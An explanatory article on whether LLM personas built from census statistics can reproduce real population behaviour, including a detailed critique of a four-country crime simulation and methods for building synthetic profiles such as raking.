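# Can AI Personas Built from Census Statistics Reproduce How Real Populations Behave?

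## What a census-based persona is and what it is meant to do

A statistical persona is a short written profile of a fictitious person whose traits come from population statistics. A researcher gives the profile to a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and asks what this person would do. The pooled answers of a few thousand personas make up a simulated population, which stands in for a real one, such as the residents of a country or the customers of a shop. The method is attractive because questioning real people is slow and expensive, and because no government can run the same year twice, with and without a new tax.

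A researcher first draws profiles from official figures, so that if 18% of adults are over 70, about 18% of the profiles are too. The model then reads each profile with a question and chooses an answer as that person. Finally, the researcher pools the choices into an aggregate (a share, a mean or a rate for the whole group) and compares it with a reference statistic, the official or survey figure for the real population.

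*S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates Chinese family finances. In one example, the model is given a household that earns 6,000 yuan a month, has 3,000 in cash and no debt, and usually spends 3,500 a month on essentials and 1,800 on other things. The household would like to make a purchase that costs 20,000 yuan. The model picks whether it waits, borrows half the price or borrows all of it, at 5% interest over 24 monthly instalments. One answer is of little use, but millions of them give the share of households that buy, and a second run with a higher credit limit gives an estimate of how much that share would change.

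Drawing the profiles and adding up the answers are ordinary statistical methods that are decades old. The new step comes between them, when a language model chooses an answer for each profile.

### Earlier simulated populations

The economist Guy Orcutt proposed the general scheme in *A new type of socio-economic system* (1957). Economic models of the time predicted only totals, and Orcutt used a small example to show that this was a problem because total output can depend on how inputs are distributed among people. In the example, 100 people each receive an input of 0, 1 or 2 units. Anyone with 0 produces nothing, and anyone with 1 or 2 produces one unit of output. If all 100 people receive 1, output is 100. If half receive 0 and half receive 2, the total input is still 100 but output drops to 50.

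Orcutt's remedy, now called microsimulation, was to give a computer thousands of individual units whose starting traits match the real population. For each unit, the computer looks up the probability of an event (such as death this month, given age and sex) and draws a random number to decide whether it happens. It then counts the results as in a census. This produces whole distributions instead of only totals, and Statistics Canada lists population ageing, the concentration of wealth and the sustainability of social security as problems that suit the method. But the method requires knowing the probabilities. Orcutt dated the first working model to 1961, and a later review by the US National Academies judged that the potential he had foreseen was largely unrealised, partly because knowledge about behaviour was so hard to obtain.

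Microsimulation also needs individual records to start from, but census offices do not release their complete files. They publish summary tables for small areas, which mostly give marginal distributions, meaning how a single trait is spread, such as the share of people in each age group. They also publish microdata, which are anonymised records of individual people or households with all their traits, but only for a sample and with the exact location removed. The simulation needs the joint distribution, meaning how several traits occur together. For example, if a town of 100 adults has 50 people under 40 and 20 people out of work, all 20 jobless adults could be under 40, or only ten could be. If one in ten jobless adults under 40 shoplifts and nobody else does, the town has two shoplifters in the first case and one in the second.

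Transport planners developed a way to create artificial households for travel simulations. In *Creating synthetic baseline populations*, Beckman, Baggerly and McKay (1996) combined tables from the 1990 US census with microdata to estimate how common each combination of traits was in each small area, then picked matching households from the microdata. In test areas assembled from the microdata, their method reproduced the joint distribution of household size and car ownership with no substantial error. The households had only traits, though. In the travel models that the National Academies describe, the synthetic population is a list, and other parts of the model simulate every choice.

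Agent-based models, by contrast, started with behaviour. Many simulated agents follow preset rules and react to one another, and the researcher watches what pattern emerges. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces these models to Thomas Schelling's work on segregation in the early 1970s. *From minds to law* (Lettieri and Pica, 2025) describes an example closer to law, Robert Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms, in which cooperation lasted when agents punished both norm-breakers and those who failed to punish norm-breakers. Models like this can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, but they are much worse at estimating how many people in a given country will break a given rule. The agents follow if-then rules, and Larooij and Törnberg note that modellers often simply assumed rules that seemed sensible to them.

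So by 2020 researchers could make a realistic list of people and build agents that act, but for most behaviour they had no good source linking people's traits to their actions.

### Silicon sampling

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2023, proposed to take that link from a language model. Their model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any country, so GPT-3's unprompted views tell a researcher little about the public. Argyle and colleagues argued that the model had nevertheless absorbed how views differ between kinds of people, and that a researcher could therefore correct the mix. In symbols, with V for a vote and B for a person's background:

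P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B

The model supplies P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a background, and a representative survey supplies P(B), how common each background is. Combining the two is called silicon sampling. A model's algorithmic fidelity is the degree to which it mirrors the patterns within human groups.

In their main test, they wrote a short first-person backstory for each respondent in the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, and had GPT-3 complete a sentence saying whom that person voted for. The table gives the Republican share of the two-party vote and how often GPT-3's choice matched the respondent's own report.

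| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Agreement, all respondents | Agreement, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

These are good results for a model not trained to predict votes, but they depend heavily on what the backstories contained. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-3 each person's party identification and ideology, neither of which a census records, and agreement reached 97% among strong partisans. Among pure independents, whose party label doesn't suggest how they will vote, agreement was little better than chance. That gives some indication of how a persona built from census traits alone might do.

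Other researchers took up the idea quickly. The paper had more than 1,300 citations by 2025, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), which also compared many ways of setting up a silicon sample. The set-ups that most often beat a benchmark made from half of the human data used little or no demographic information, even though the method relies on demographic profiles. Persona traits do matter in some settings. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), adding a country label in a simulation of the European Social Survey raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The same paper cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed results.

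### Totals, subgroups and individuals

A claim that a simulated population "matches" a real one can be about totals, subgroups or individuals. A claim about totals might be that 39% of simulated people vote Republican, compared with 40% of real people. A claim about subgroups makes the same comparison within groups such as women, the unemployed or independents. A claim about individuals would be that the model can simulate a specific person. Argyle and colleagues declined to make that claim for GPT-3, and it makes no sense for a census-based persona, because the person does not exist.

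A simulation can be accurate for a whole population but wrong for its subgroups. If it puts men ten points too high and women ten points too low, and the two groups are equally large, the errors cancel out in the total. The total can also be wrong. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that synthetic surveys estimated US public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

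### Three uses, three standards of evidence

How much of this matters depends on what the personas are used for. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses into exploring, substituting and predicting.

Exploring means trying out question wordings or looking for hypotheses before a study with real people. The standard here can be low because mistakes will show up in the real study and the cost is small. One of Argyle and colleagues' experiments cost $29 in model fees.

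Substituting means replacing the human sample with personas, so the spread of answers and the subgroups have to be right as well. The best results come from narrow commercial settings. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes work by PyMC Labs with Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. One technique ranked the products by purchase intent at about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer twice. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* objects to substitution because a poll gathers new data about what people think, whereas a silicon sample is a model and gathers none. That seems right about polls, but it is a weaker objection to forecasting, where everyone expects a model. Orcutt's simulations produced no new data either.

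Predicting means saying what a population will do, for example after a price rise or a change in the law. People often do not do what they tell a survey they will, so this use needs the strongest evidence, a comparison with recorded behaviour that was not used to build the personas. Kutzner and colleagues complain that researchers often cite evidence for the exploratory use to support the predictive one.

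### Who builds them, and how large they have become

Orcutt thought in terms of about ten thousand units, whereas *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026), published in August 2026, describes a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive, with up to 1,290 traits each. The collection is meant to let developers test chatbots, websites and apps on simulated users. It can also be used for market questions, such as what share of shoppers would keep buying soda if a six-pack cost $2 more. The project ran 18,189 trials, so nearly all of the records have never been used in one. It released about a million records, matched as far as possible to world figures on four marginal distributions (age, region, gender identity, and urban or rural residence). In a separate check, agents behaved as their profiles said in 366 of 400 trials. This check doesn't show whether real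 people with those profiles behave the same way, and the project recommends human studies before anyone applies its results to real populations.

The S²-MAS collection holds 500 million household personas, built from survey data and then aligned with selected population margins. Of these, 12 million made the purchase decision described earlier, each under two sets of conditions, in just under four hours on 14 graphics processors. Accuracy has not grown with size. On held-out survey questions, the project's specially trained model picked the recorded answer 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for a baseline that gives everybody the most common answer. In a separate test on 1,060 households, a larger model from the same project underestimated average yearly spending by 19.7%.

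Adding more personas would not fix an error like that. If half of a population would say yes, 10,000 random personas give an estimate of that share with a standard error of about half a percentage point, and 12 million make the random error negligible. The error in how the model chooses is the same at any sample size. Orcutt doubted in 1957 that going from ten thousand units to millions would gain much, unless the user wanted predictions for very small groups.

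Companies already survey AI personas in place of people, although it is not settled whether personas behave like real populations. Aaru gives thousands of agents traits such as age, income, zip code and gender, then surveys them, according to Fortune (2026). Its competitor Simile starts from human panellists instead of official tables. The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026) reports that Simile's clients include the pharmacy chain CVS and the consultancy Deloitte, and that it has raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation. Its customers select a population on a web page and run hundreds of thousands to millions of agents, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99%. Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* explains that the polling firm Gallup is a partner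 and is validating the method independently. Political campaigns are also interested, and for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters.

### The question in testable form

Testing whether a simulated population behaves like a real one involves four comparisons, close to the levels that Kutzner and colleagues use: whether the total is the same, whether the simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do, whether the subgroups differ in the same direction and by the same amount, and whether the simulated population changes as the real one did when conditions change.

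A simulation can pass one of these and fail another, as in the vote figures above. The simulated total for 2012 is within 1.3 points of the survey, but between 2016 and 2020 the Republican share fell by 6.5 points in the survey and rose by 4 in the simulation. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 backstories lacked two of the earlier traits and the election took place after GPT-3's training data ended. Still, a forecaster who trusted the simulation because of its earlier totals would have predicted a Republican gain instead of a loss.

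## A worked case: simulated crime rates in four countries

Crime is hard to reproduce in a simulated population because offences are rare, offenders hide them and police records miss many of them. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 personas in each of four countries the chance to steal a bag, attack a stranger and sell sex. They compared the theft and assault rates with official figures and concluded that the simulated rates "largely reflect real-world statistics". The appendices contain the sampling program, the scenes, the prompt and tables of who offended, so readers can trace how each total arose.

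The four countries are identified only by letter, with A and B developed and C and D developing. Country A is almost certainly the United States, because 62% of its people are Christian, 14.3% are immigrants, gun ownership is legal and common, and its crime rates match US figures. Country D, where 79.8% of people are Hindu, is probably India.

### Drawing the profiles

A short program draws each persona one trait at a time. It first picks an age, with every age from 18 to 65 equally likely, then a sex (51% male) and a level of education from the country's distribution. It then draws drug use at a rate that depends on sex and age, gang involvement at a rate that depends on sex, and employment. An employed persona gets a random income that depends on education and sex, and an unemployed one gets a fixed benefit. Wang and colleagues call this hierarchical sampling because some draws depend on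 earlier ones.

Country A's overall drug-use rate is 25%. Wang and colleagues assume that men are 1.3 times as likely as women to use drugs, and that people aged 25 or younger are 1.75 times as likely as older people. Multiplying 25% by those factors alone would push the national average too high, so the program also divides by 1.3225.

| Group in Country A | Calculation | Drug-use rate |
|---|---|---|
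| Women over 25 | 25% ÷ 1.3225 | 19% |
| Men over 25 | 25% × 1.3 ÷ 1.3225 | 25% |
| Women up to 25 | 25% × 1.75 ÷ 1.3225 | 33% |
| Men up to 25 | 25% × 1.3 × 1.75 ÷ 1.3225 | 43% |

The divisor is 1.15 × 1.15, which is right if half the population is male and a fifth is 25 or younger. Only about a sixth of the simulated people are that young, so the average is 24.5%, which is close enough to a quarter. The meaning of the trait is a bigger problem. About a quarter of Americans tell the National Survey on Drug Use and Health that they used an illicit drug, including marijuana, in the past year. The profile represents all of them as people who state "I use drugs".

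Income follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of income follows a bell curve and a few people earn far more than the rest. For people in Country A who finished high school, the listed income is $40,901. The program lowers it to about $37,100 for women and raises it to about $44,500 for men, then adds random variation. If the program's spread setting of 0.25 is the standard deviation of log income, 95% of those women earn between about $22,700 and $60,600.

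The unemployed are far poorer. Wang and colleagues list Country A's benefit as $4,138 a month, but the personas who committed assault, nearly all of them unemployed, had an average income of $5,446 a year, so the profiles must have given $4,138 as the income for a whole year. The simulated population therefore has a small group of nearly destitute people and a large group in work, with hardly anyone in between.

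Some links between traits are missing too. Wang and colleagues write that their method reflects the relation between sex and employment and between age and gang involvement, but in the printed program, employment depends only on country, and gang involvement only on country and sex. The employment rate of 95.9% looks like 100% minus the unemployment rate. Official unemployment figures leave out students, homemakers and people who have retired early, so the simulation seems to treat them all as employed.

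### Three scenes and a forced choice

The program turns these traits into a first-person paragraph, which can end with the country's name and a description of its development, social cohesion, gun laws and migration. The prompt describes the model as a character simulation system, then gives it this profile, a scene and three options. The model must answer with one letter and no explanation.

In the theft scene, the persona craves luxury and status, walks past an expensive boutique and sees an Hermès bag far beyond their means. They can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away. In the assault scene, a stranger in a bar spills beer on the persona, laughs at the request for an apology and shoves them again. After grabbing a bottle, the persona can walk away, hit the stranger on the head with it, or yell and call security. In the third scene, the persona is in a foreign city, short of money,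 and a stranger offers a large sum for sex. The persona can agree, refuse or ask for more.

The scenes override part of the profile. Every persona craves luxury in the first one, whatever their age or income, and every persona has already picked up the bottle in the second. The prompt also ends with a sample answer, the letter B. In the appendix's ordering of the options, B means stealing the bag in the first scene and hitting the stranger in the second. A sample like that can pull a model towards the letter shown, and a rerun with a different letter would measure the size of this effect.

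The sex-trade scene has no official rate for comparison, so it is not evidence for or against the match. It is also unclear which answers count as the offence. Wang and colleagues describe every scene as having one illegal option, but here they attach the legal consequences to both agreeing and negotiating.

Wang and colleagues ran the scenes on two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Each persona answered a scene once at temperature 1, a setting where the model picks each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer. These main runs leave out the punishment impression, the sentence on expected legal consequences, which they varied separately. Newer models now outperform both, and nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the crime scenes on a newer one. The paper also simulates a labour dispute between a company and three workers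 under changing laws, but it does not compare the outcome with real data.

### Simulated and recorded rates

Each country has 10,000 personas, so a rate per 10,000 is also a count of personas. The table compares the two models' results with the recorded offences per 10,000 people. Country A's recorded theft rate of 135, for example, is 0.0135 in the paper's units.

| Per 10,000 | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D |
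|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, recorded | 135 | 157 | 1 | 4 |
| Theft, Qwen | 116 | 179 | 3 | 28 |
| Theft, Llama | 103 | 159 | 10 | 241 |
| Assault, recorded | 26 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Assault, Qwen | 25 | 22 | 1 | 217 |
| Assault, Llama | 1,199 | 713 | 3,624 | 4,100 |

Qwen's theft figures are the best result here. They are 14% too low for Country A and 13% too high for Country B, and they rank the four countries correctly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Qwen's assault figures are also close in Countries A to C, but in Country D they are 72 times the recorded rate.

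Llama does about as well on theft in Countries A and B. Its assault estimates are far off, with 12% of personas in Country A and 41% in Country D hitting a stranger on the head with a bottle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Llama tends to overestimate assault, but describe its estimates as reasonable for most countries. That description is wrong for assault, where even Llama's closest estimate is off by a factor of 42.

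Within this method, the only reason to believe Qwen over Llama is that Qwen's totals are closer to the records. Both models read the same scene and profiles from the same program, yet their assault rates for Country A differ by a factor of 48. By contrast, other models have been extremely passive. Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, gave language models ten conflict scenes from a validated questionnaire, with personas of different races, ages and US counties. When the models had to choose from ten fixed responses, ranging from ignoring the provocation to hitting or kicking the other person, all of them picked the most passive ones for every persona.

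Small errors are also easy to achieve when the predicted event is rare. Wang and colleagues highlight that Qwen's errors do not exceed 0.002 in Countries A to C, although Country B's theft error is 0.0021. A forecast of no assaults would be off by 0.0026, 0.0017 and 0.0001 in those countries, so it would stay within 0.002 in Countries B and C and narrowly exceed it in Country A. Across all four countries, the forecast of zero has a total assault error of 0.0047, compared with 0.0222 for Qwen. Theft is a fairer test because recorded theft in Countries A and B is well above zero, and Qwen clearly beats a forecast of zero there.

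Wang and colleagues report an assault error of 0.0000 for Country C, but this match rests on a single assault among 10,000 personas. With one offence in 10,000, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true rate runs from about 0.000003 to 0.00056, which includes rates five times higher and thirty times lower than the recorded rate of 0.0001. The three simulated thefts in Country C have an interval of about 0.00006 to 0.0009. Measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to within about 10% would take around a million personas, because the relative error of a rare count is about one divided by the square root of the count, so the simulation would need to produce about 100 offences.

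According to the abstract NeurIPS lists for *Law in Silico*, the agents largely reproduce crime trends. In the revised version, published in July 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) drop that phrase and write that they "calibrate agent behaviors against real-world crime data". If calibrating means adjusting the agents until their rates fit the records, agreement with those records is no longer evidence that the method works.

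### From one choice to a yearly rate

The simulated and recorded rates also measure different things. A recorded rate is the number of offences that reach police files per resident per year. A simulated rate is the share of personas who offend in a single scene written to tempt them. Three quantities connect the two:

recorded offences per person per year = tempting situations per person per year × chance of offending in each × chance that the police record the offence

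The simulation estimates only the chance that a person offends when tempted. That chance can be compared directly with a recorded crime rate only if the number of such temptations a person meets in a year, multiplied by the share of offences the police record, equals 1. This would be true, for example, if people met ten such temptations a year and the police recorded one offence in ten.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that twice a year each person walks past a bag they badly want, and that the police record 30% of thefts. Qwen's 0.0116 chance of stealing the bag then gives 10,000 × 2 × 0.0116 × 0.3, or about 70 recorded thefts per 10,000 people, about half the real figure of 135. Ten such temptations a year would give 348, more than twice the real figure.

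For assault, the conversion can reverse which of the two models looks more accurate. Suppose an adult is shoved by a stranger in a bar, with a bottle in hand, once every 20 years, and the police record half of the attacks that follow. Qwen's chance of 0.0025 then gives 0.6 recorded assaults per 10,000 people a year, and Llama's chance of 0.1199 gives 30. The real figure is 26, so under these assumptions Llama is nearly right and Qwen is too low by a factor of about 40. The assumptions are guesses, but so is the paper's implicit assumption that everyone gets into this situation once a year and the police record every attack.

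A full conversion would also need more scenes, because the official categories cover much more than one boutique and one bar. Recorded larceny-theft in the US includes stolen bicycles, picked pockets and goods taken from cars. Most assaults are between people who know each other. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Crime in the Nation, 2023* (2024), strangers attacked only 12.8% of assault victims. If that share also holds for serious assaults, the figure to compare with the bar scene is about 3 per 10,000 instead of 26.

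The simulated population also differs from the real one. It has nobody under 18, but under-18s accounted for 73,332 of the 701,082 property-crime arrests in the FBI summary, or about a tenth. The official rates are per resident, including children and pensioners. A thief who steals twenty times in a year can add as many as twenty offences to the records, while a persona can steal only once.

The reference statistic itself changes from year to year. *Crime Known to Law Enforcement, 2024* (Remrey and Smith, 2026), a US Bureau of Justice Statistics report, put larceny-theft at 143 offences per 10,000 people in 2023 and 133 in 2024. Qwen's error for Country A is 19, about twice that one-year change. By that standard, a simulation that comes within 20 of the recorded rate is quite accurate, provided the two rates measure the same thing.

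### Who commits the simulated crimes

Wang and colleagues also report that, as in real data, personas who are young, male, poorly educated, poor, drug-using or gang-involved offend more. In Country A, the simulated thieves are 31 years old on average and everyone else is 41.5, and 1.39% of men steal compared with 0.82% of women. Most of these differences are in the right direction, but some are far too large.

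Drug use is the clearest case. In Country A, 4.39% of the personas who use drugs stole the bag, and none of the roughly 7,500 others did. Across all four countries and all three scenes, Qwen chose the offence for only one persona who does not use drugs, and that offence was selling sex in Country C.

Unemployment matters nearly as much. In Country A, 18.27% of unemployed personas stole the bag, compared with 0.39% of employed ones. Only 4.1% of personas were unemployed, but they committed about two thirds of the thefts in this table (about 75 of roughly 112) and about 20 of the 22 assaults.

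The program draws drug use and employment independently, so about 100 of the 10,000 personas are both unemployed and drug users. Every thief uses drugs, so the 75 unemployed thieves must all be among those 100. In the Qwen simulation, about three quarters of unemployed drug users therefore steal the bag, compared with about 1.6% of employed drug users and none of the other personas.

Country A's simulated theft rate thus depends mostly on the number of unemployed drug users, which the sampling program sets. If drug users were twice as likely as other people to be out of work, and the overall rates of drug use and unemployment stayed the same, the group would grow from about 100 to about 160, and thefts from about 112 to about 158 per 10,000. The simulated rate would go from too low to too high without any change in the model.

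Real thieves are a much more mixed group. In a national US survey of 43,000 adults, which Blanco and colleagues analysed in 2008, 11.3% said they had shoplifted at some point in their lives. Shoplifting was more common among people with higher incomes and some college education. Lifetime shoplifting is a broader measure than one theft of an expensive bag, and people can steal in their youth and earn well later. Still, these findings don't fit a population in which two thirds of thieves are destitute. In the US government's 2016 survey of prison inmates, about four in ten state prisoners said they had been using drugs at the time of their offence. Some of the others may have used drugs at other times, but many may never have used them.

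Police data can't settle the matter, because they describe only the offenders who are caught. According to the FBI summary, police cleared 13.9% of reported property crimes in 2023, mostly through arrests. If poor drug users are easier to catch than well-off shoplifters, arrest records will exaggerate the link between poverty, drugs and theft. A model trained on a lot of text about arrests and prosecutions could have learned the same exaggeration.

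Some models get even the directions wrong. Myers and Gao also measured the probability each model assigned to a violent, a non-violent and a pacifist reply to each conflict. The models rated 15-year-olds as less violent than 25- and 35-year-olds, although criminologists find that adolescents are more prone to violence. Myers and Gao suspect that the models gave cautious answers in case a real teenager was asking.

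Because almost all simulated offenders are drug users, a country's simulated crime rate can't be much higher than its drug-use rate. The input drug-use rates are 25% for Country A, 11.8% for B, 7.5% for D and 0.053% for C. At Country C's rate, about five of 10,000 personas would be expected to use drugs. Based on the percentages in the subgroup table, there were 11 drug users in the theft run, seven in the sex-trade run and four in the assault run. One of those four, an employed 18-year-old woman with less than a high-school education, committed the country's only simulated assault.

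So Qwen's low crime rates for Country C come at least partly from the drug figure that Wang and colleagues supplied. That figure, one in 1,900, looks more like a count of users registered with the authorities than a survey estimate, which seems to be the source of Country A's 25%. If so, Country C's simulated crime is low because its official drug figure is low, and we can learn little from the match about how well Qwen models behaviour there.

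The subgroup results also contradict each other in places. In the paper's text, 0.14% of Country A's immigrants steal, compared with 1.14% of everyone else, which Wang and colleagues present as agreeing with real-world statistics. In the main table for Country A, the figures are nearly equal, at 1.02% and 1.12%. With about 1,400 immigrant personas, that is two thieves according to the text and about fifteen according to the table. Immigrants commit assault less often than others in the text and more often in the table, but these rates amount to one immigrant assailant and about four, respectively, which is too few to support a conclusion about immigrants. In the same table, the personas who sold sex had an average income of $77,786, compared with $58,066 for those who didn't, although the text links crime to low income.

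### Unrecorded crime

Both models simulate higher crime rates in the developing countries than official records show, especially in Country D. Wang and colleagues argue that the gap comes from the records rather than the models, because rural populations, few police and low registration of cases leave many offences unrecorded. They think the simulated rates may therefore be closer to the truth than the official ones.

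The premise is sound, because criminologists have long known that police records miss much crime. They measure the gap with victimisation surveys, which ask a random sample of people whether anyone has robbed or attacked them recently and whether they told the police. Victims in the US National Crime Victimization Survey say the police heard about roughly 30% of property crimes and somewhat under half of violent ones.

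But some crime goes unrecorded in rich countries too, which weakens the match between simulated and real rates there. If the police hear of 30% of thefts in Country A, the true rate is about 450 per 10,000 instead of 135, and Qwen's 116 is about a quarter of it. If they hear of 45% of assaults, the true rate is about 58, and Qwen's 25 is less than half of it. Without separate evidence on how complete each country's records are, Wang and colleagues can't treat the records as correct where the simulation agrees with them and as incomplete where it doesn't.

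If the simulated rates are the true yearly rates, as the paper takes them to be, then dividing the recorded rate by the simulated rate gives the share of offences that the police recorded.

| Share of offences recorded, if the model is right | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, assault | 104% | 2.2% |
| Country C, assault | 100% | 0.03% |
| Country D, theft | 14% | 1.7% |
| Country D, assault | 1.4% | 0.07% |

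Qwen's 14% for theft in Country D is believable. The other figures for Country D are much harder to accept, and the two models can't both be right, since their assault figures imply recording rates that differ by a factor of 19. Llama's 2.2% for Country A conflicts with the American survey. Under-recording also can't explain why Qwen greatly overestimates assault in Country D but not at all in Country C, another developing country, unless Country C's police record almost every assault.

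A victimisation survey in Country D would test the assault claim cheaply, because the competing rates are so far apart. A survey of 5,000 adults would find about 108 victims if 217 people in 10,000 suffered such an attack each year, but only one or two if the police records were complete. Hospital records of head injuries would give a second estimate that doesn't depend on the police. Researchers could also compare regions. If poor recording explains the excess, simulated and recorded rates should be closer where the police record crime more thoroughly.

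An ordinary victimisation survey is the wrong instrument for the theft scene, because the victim is a shop. Remrey and Smith count 4.54 million larceny-theft offences in the US in 2024 but only 2.93 million individual victimisations, so more than a third of the offences had no individual victim. Measuring unrecorded shoplifting requires surveys of businesses or anonymous surveys that ask people what they have stolen. The anonymous surveys fit the simulation better, because a persona's answer is also a report about an offender.

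Researchers could also test whether Qwen's associations with Country D raise its simulated crime rates, without collecting new data there. In Qwen's runs, 28.26% of drug users in Country D hit the stranger with the bottle, compared with 0.90% of those in Country A. The two groups also differ in income, education and religion, so the test would have to keep each profile fixed and change only the country's name and description. If the rate still jumped, the increase would come from what Qwen associates with the country, and a survey of real people there could check whether that association is true.

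## Turning official tables into individual profiles

Every census-based persona needs values for all its traits at once, but statistical offices mostly publish figures for one, two or three traits at a time. The four-country crime study, for example, assigned unemployment and drug use in two independent draws, so the number of unemployed drug users, on which most of the theft depended, did not come from any official table. Several methods can turn tables into profiles, and they differ in which links between traits they keep.

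### Independent draws

The simplest method is to draw each trait independently from its marginal distribution. It needs only the most widely published tables, and with enough personas it reproduces them almost exactly. But it removes every link between traits.

In a hypothetical town with 500 working men and 500 working women, 90% of the men operate machines and 90% of the women do care work, so each job employs half of the workers. Drawing each persona's sex and job independently from those totals would instead put about half of the men and half of the women in each job.

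| | Men, machines | Men, care | Women, machines | Women, care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real town | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Independent draws | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Both rows contain 500 men, 500 women, 500 machine operators and 500 care workers, so checking one trait at a time doesn't reveal the error. We can measure it by applying total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, to the four combinations of sex and job. Each combination differs by 200 people, or 0.2 of the town, so the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4. This is also the largest error in the share of any group that the table can define. Here that group is male machine operators and female care workers together, who make up 90% of the real town and 50% of the simulated one.

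Whether this matters depends on the question. Suppose that 30% of machine operators and 10% of care workers would join a strike, whatever their sex. The simulated town then gives the correct total of 20%. But in the real town 28% of men and 12% of women would strike, while in the simulated one 20% of each would, so the simulation loses the 16-point gap between the sexes. If the behaviour depends on the combination of traits, as in the earlier example of the young, jobless shoplifters, the total is wrong too.

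Drawing each trait independently also produces implausible people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, give the example of someone who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance. They avoided the problem by sampling 1,000 personas per US state from Census Bureau tables that show age, sex, race and state together. That works for the few traits such tables cover.

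### Chained draws

To add more traits, researchers often draw them in sequence, each one conditional on some of the traits already drawn. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, built the personas for an experiment on simulated friendships this way. They took gender, age and race together from US Census data, then drew a religion given the persona's race, and a political party given the persona's gender and race:

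P(gender, age, race, religion, party) = P(gender, age, race) × P(religion | race) × P(party | gender, race)

The chain keeps the relationships between traits that appear together in one of its three factors and ignores the rest. It makes religion depend only on race, so a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old of the same race are equally likely to be nonreligious. Party does not depend on religion in the chain either, so a white evangelical and a white atheist of the same gender are equally likely to be Republicans, though in reality the evangelical is far more likely to be one.

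A longer chain could restore these links, but only if someone has published the tables, and the tables quickly become too large to fill. Two sexes, six age groups and South Korea's 17 provinces make 204 combinations. With nine classes of occupation and seven levels of education there are 12,852, so a survey of 10,000 people would average less than one respondent per combination.

### Sampling real records

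Researchers who have microdata can copy whole individual records instead of assembling profiles from tables. The US Census Bureau publishes such files from its American Community Survey every year, covering about 1% of the population. A record of a 34-year-old nurse who rents a flat and has two children preserves all the links among those traits, including any that the tables leave out. Microdata can also preserve households. *LLMSynthor* (2025) starts from the survey's household records for South Carolina, which are difficult to work with because households vary in size and their members have to fit together.

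Each record has a weight for the number of people it represents, because some kinds of people are less likely to answer a survey. *GTA* (2026), a traffic simulation with language-model agents, draws its people from a 2017 German travel survey and rescales the weights to add up to the desired population. A record with a weight of 2.7 always produces two simulated people, and the remaining 0.7 determines its chance of producing a third.

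Copying is the safest method for the traits that a survey asked about, but it has drawbacks. The sample may miss rare kinds of people or repeat one unusual person many times. The published US records locate people only within areas of at least 100,000 residents. The data can also be old. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, describe a persona sampler "based on census data" that uses the Adult Income dataset, a machine-learning benchmark made from 1994 US records. They acknowledge that its population differs considerably from today's and argue that this doesn't matter for testing their method. That is reasonable, but readers can learn little from the label "census-based" about whom the personas represent.

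### Raking

Microdata show how traits go together in a large region, and published totals show how many people of each kind live in a particular town. Raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, combines the two. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published the procedure in 1940, and *GenWorld* (2026), which presents a city simulation, lists it among the common ways to synthesise a population. Beckman and colleagues used it to create the artificial households for travel models described earlier.

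Suppose that a regional survey has 60 men and 40 women, and that 50 of these 100 people do manual work and 50 do office work. A nearby town has 1,000 workers. Its official totals are 500 men, 500 women, 400 manual workers and 600 office workers, but no table shows how many of the men do manual work. Raking starts from the survey and adjusts it to one set of totals at a time:

| | Men, manual | Men, office | Women, manual | Women, office | All men | All manual |
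|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Match totals by sex | 333 | 167 | 125 | 375 | 500 | 458 |
| Match totals by job | 291 | 185 | 109 | 415 | 476 | 400 |
| Match sex again | 306 | 194 | 104 | 396 | 500 | 410 |
| Match job again | 299 | 197 | 101 | 403 | 496 | 400 |
| After more rounds | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 400 |

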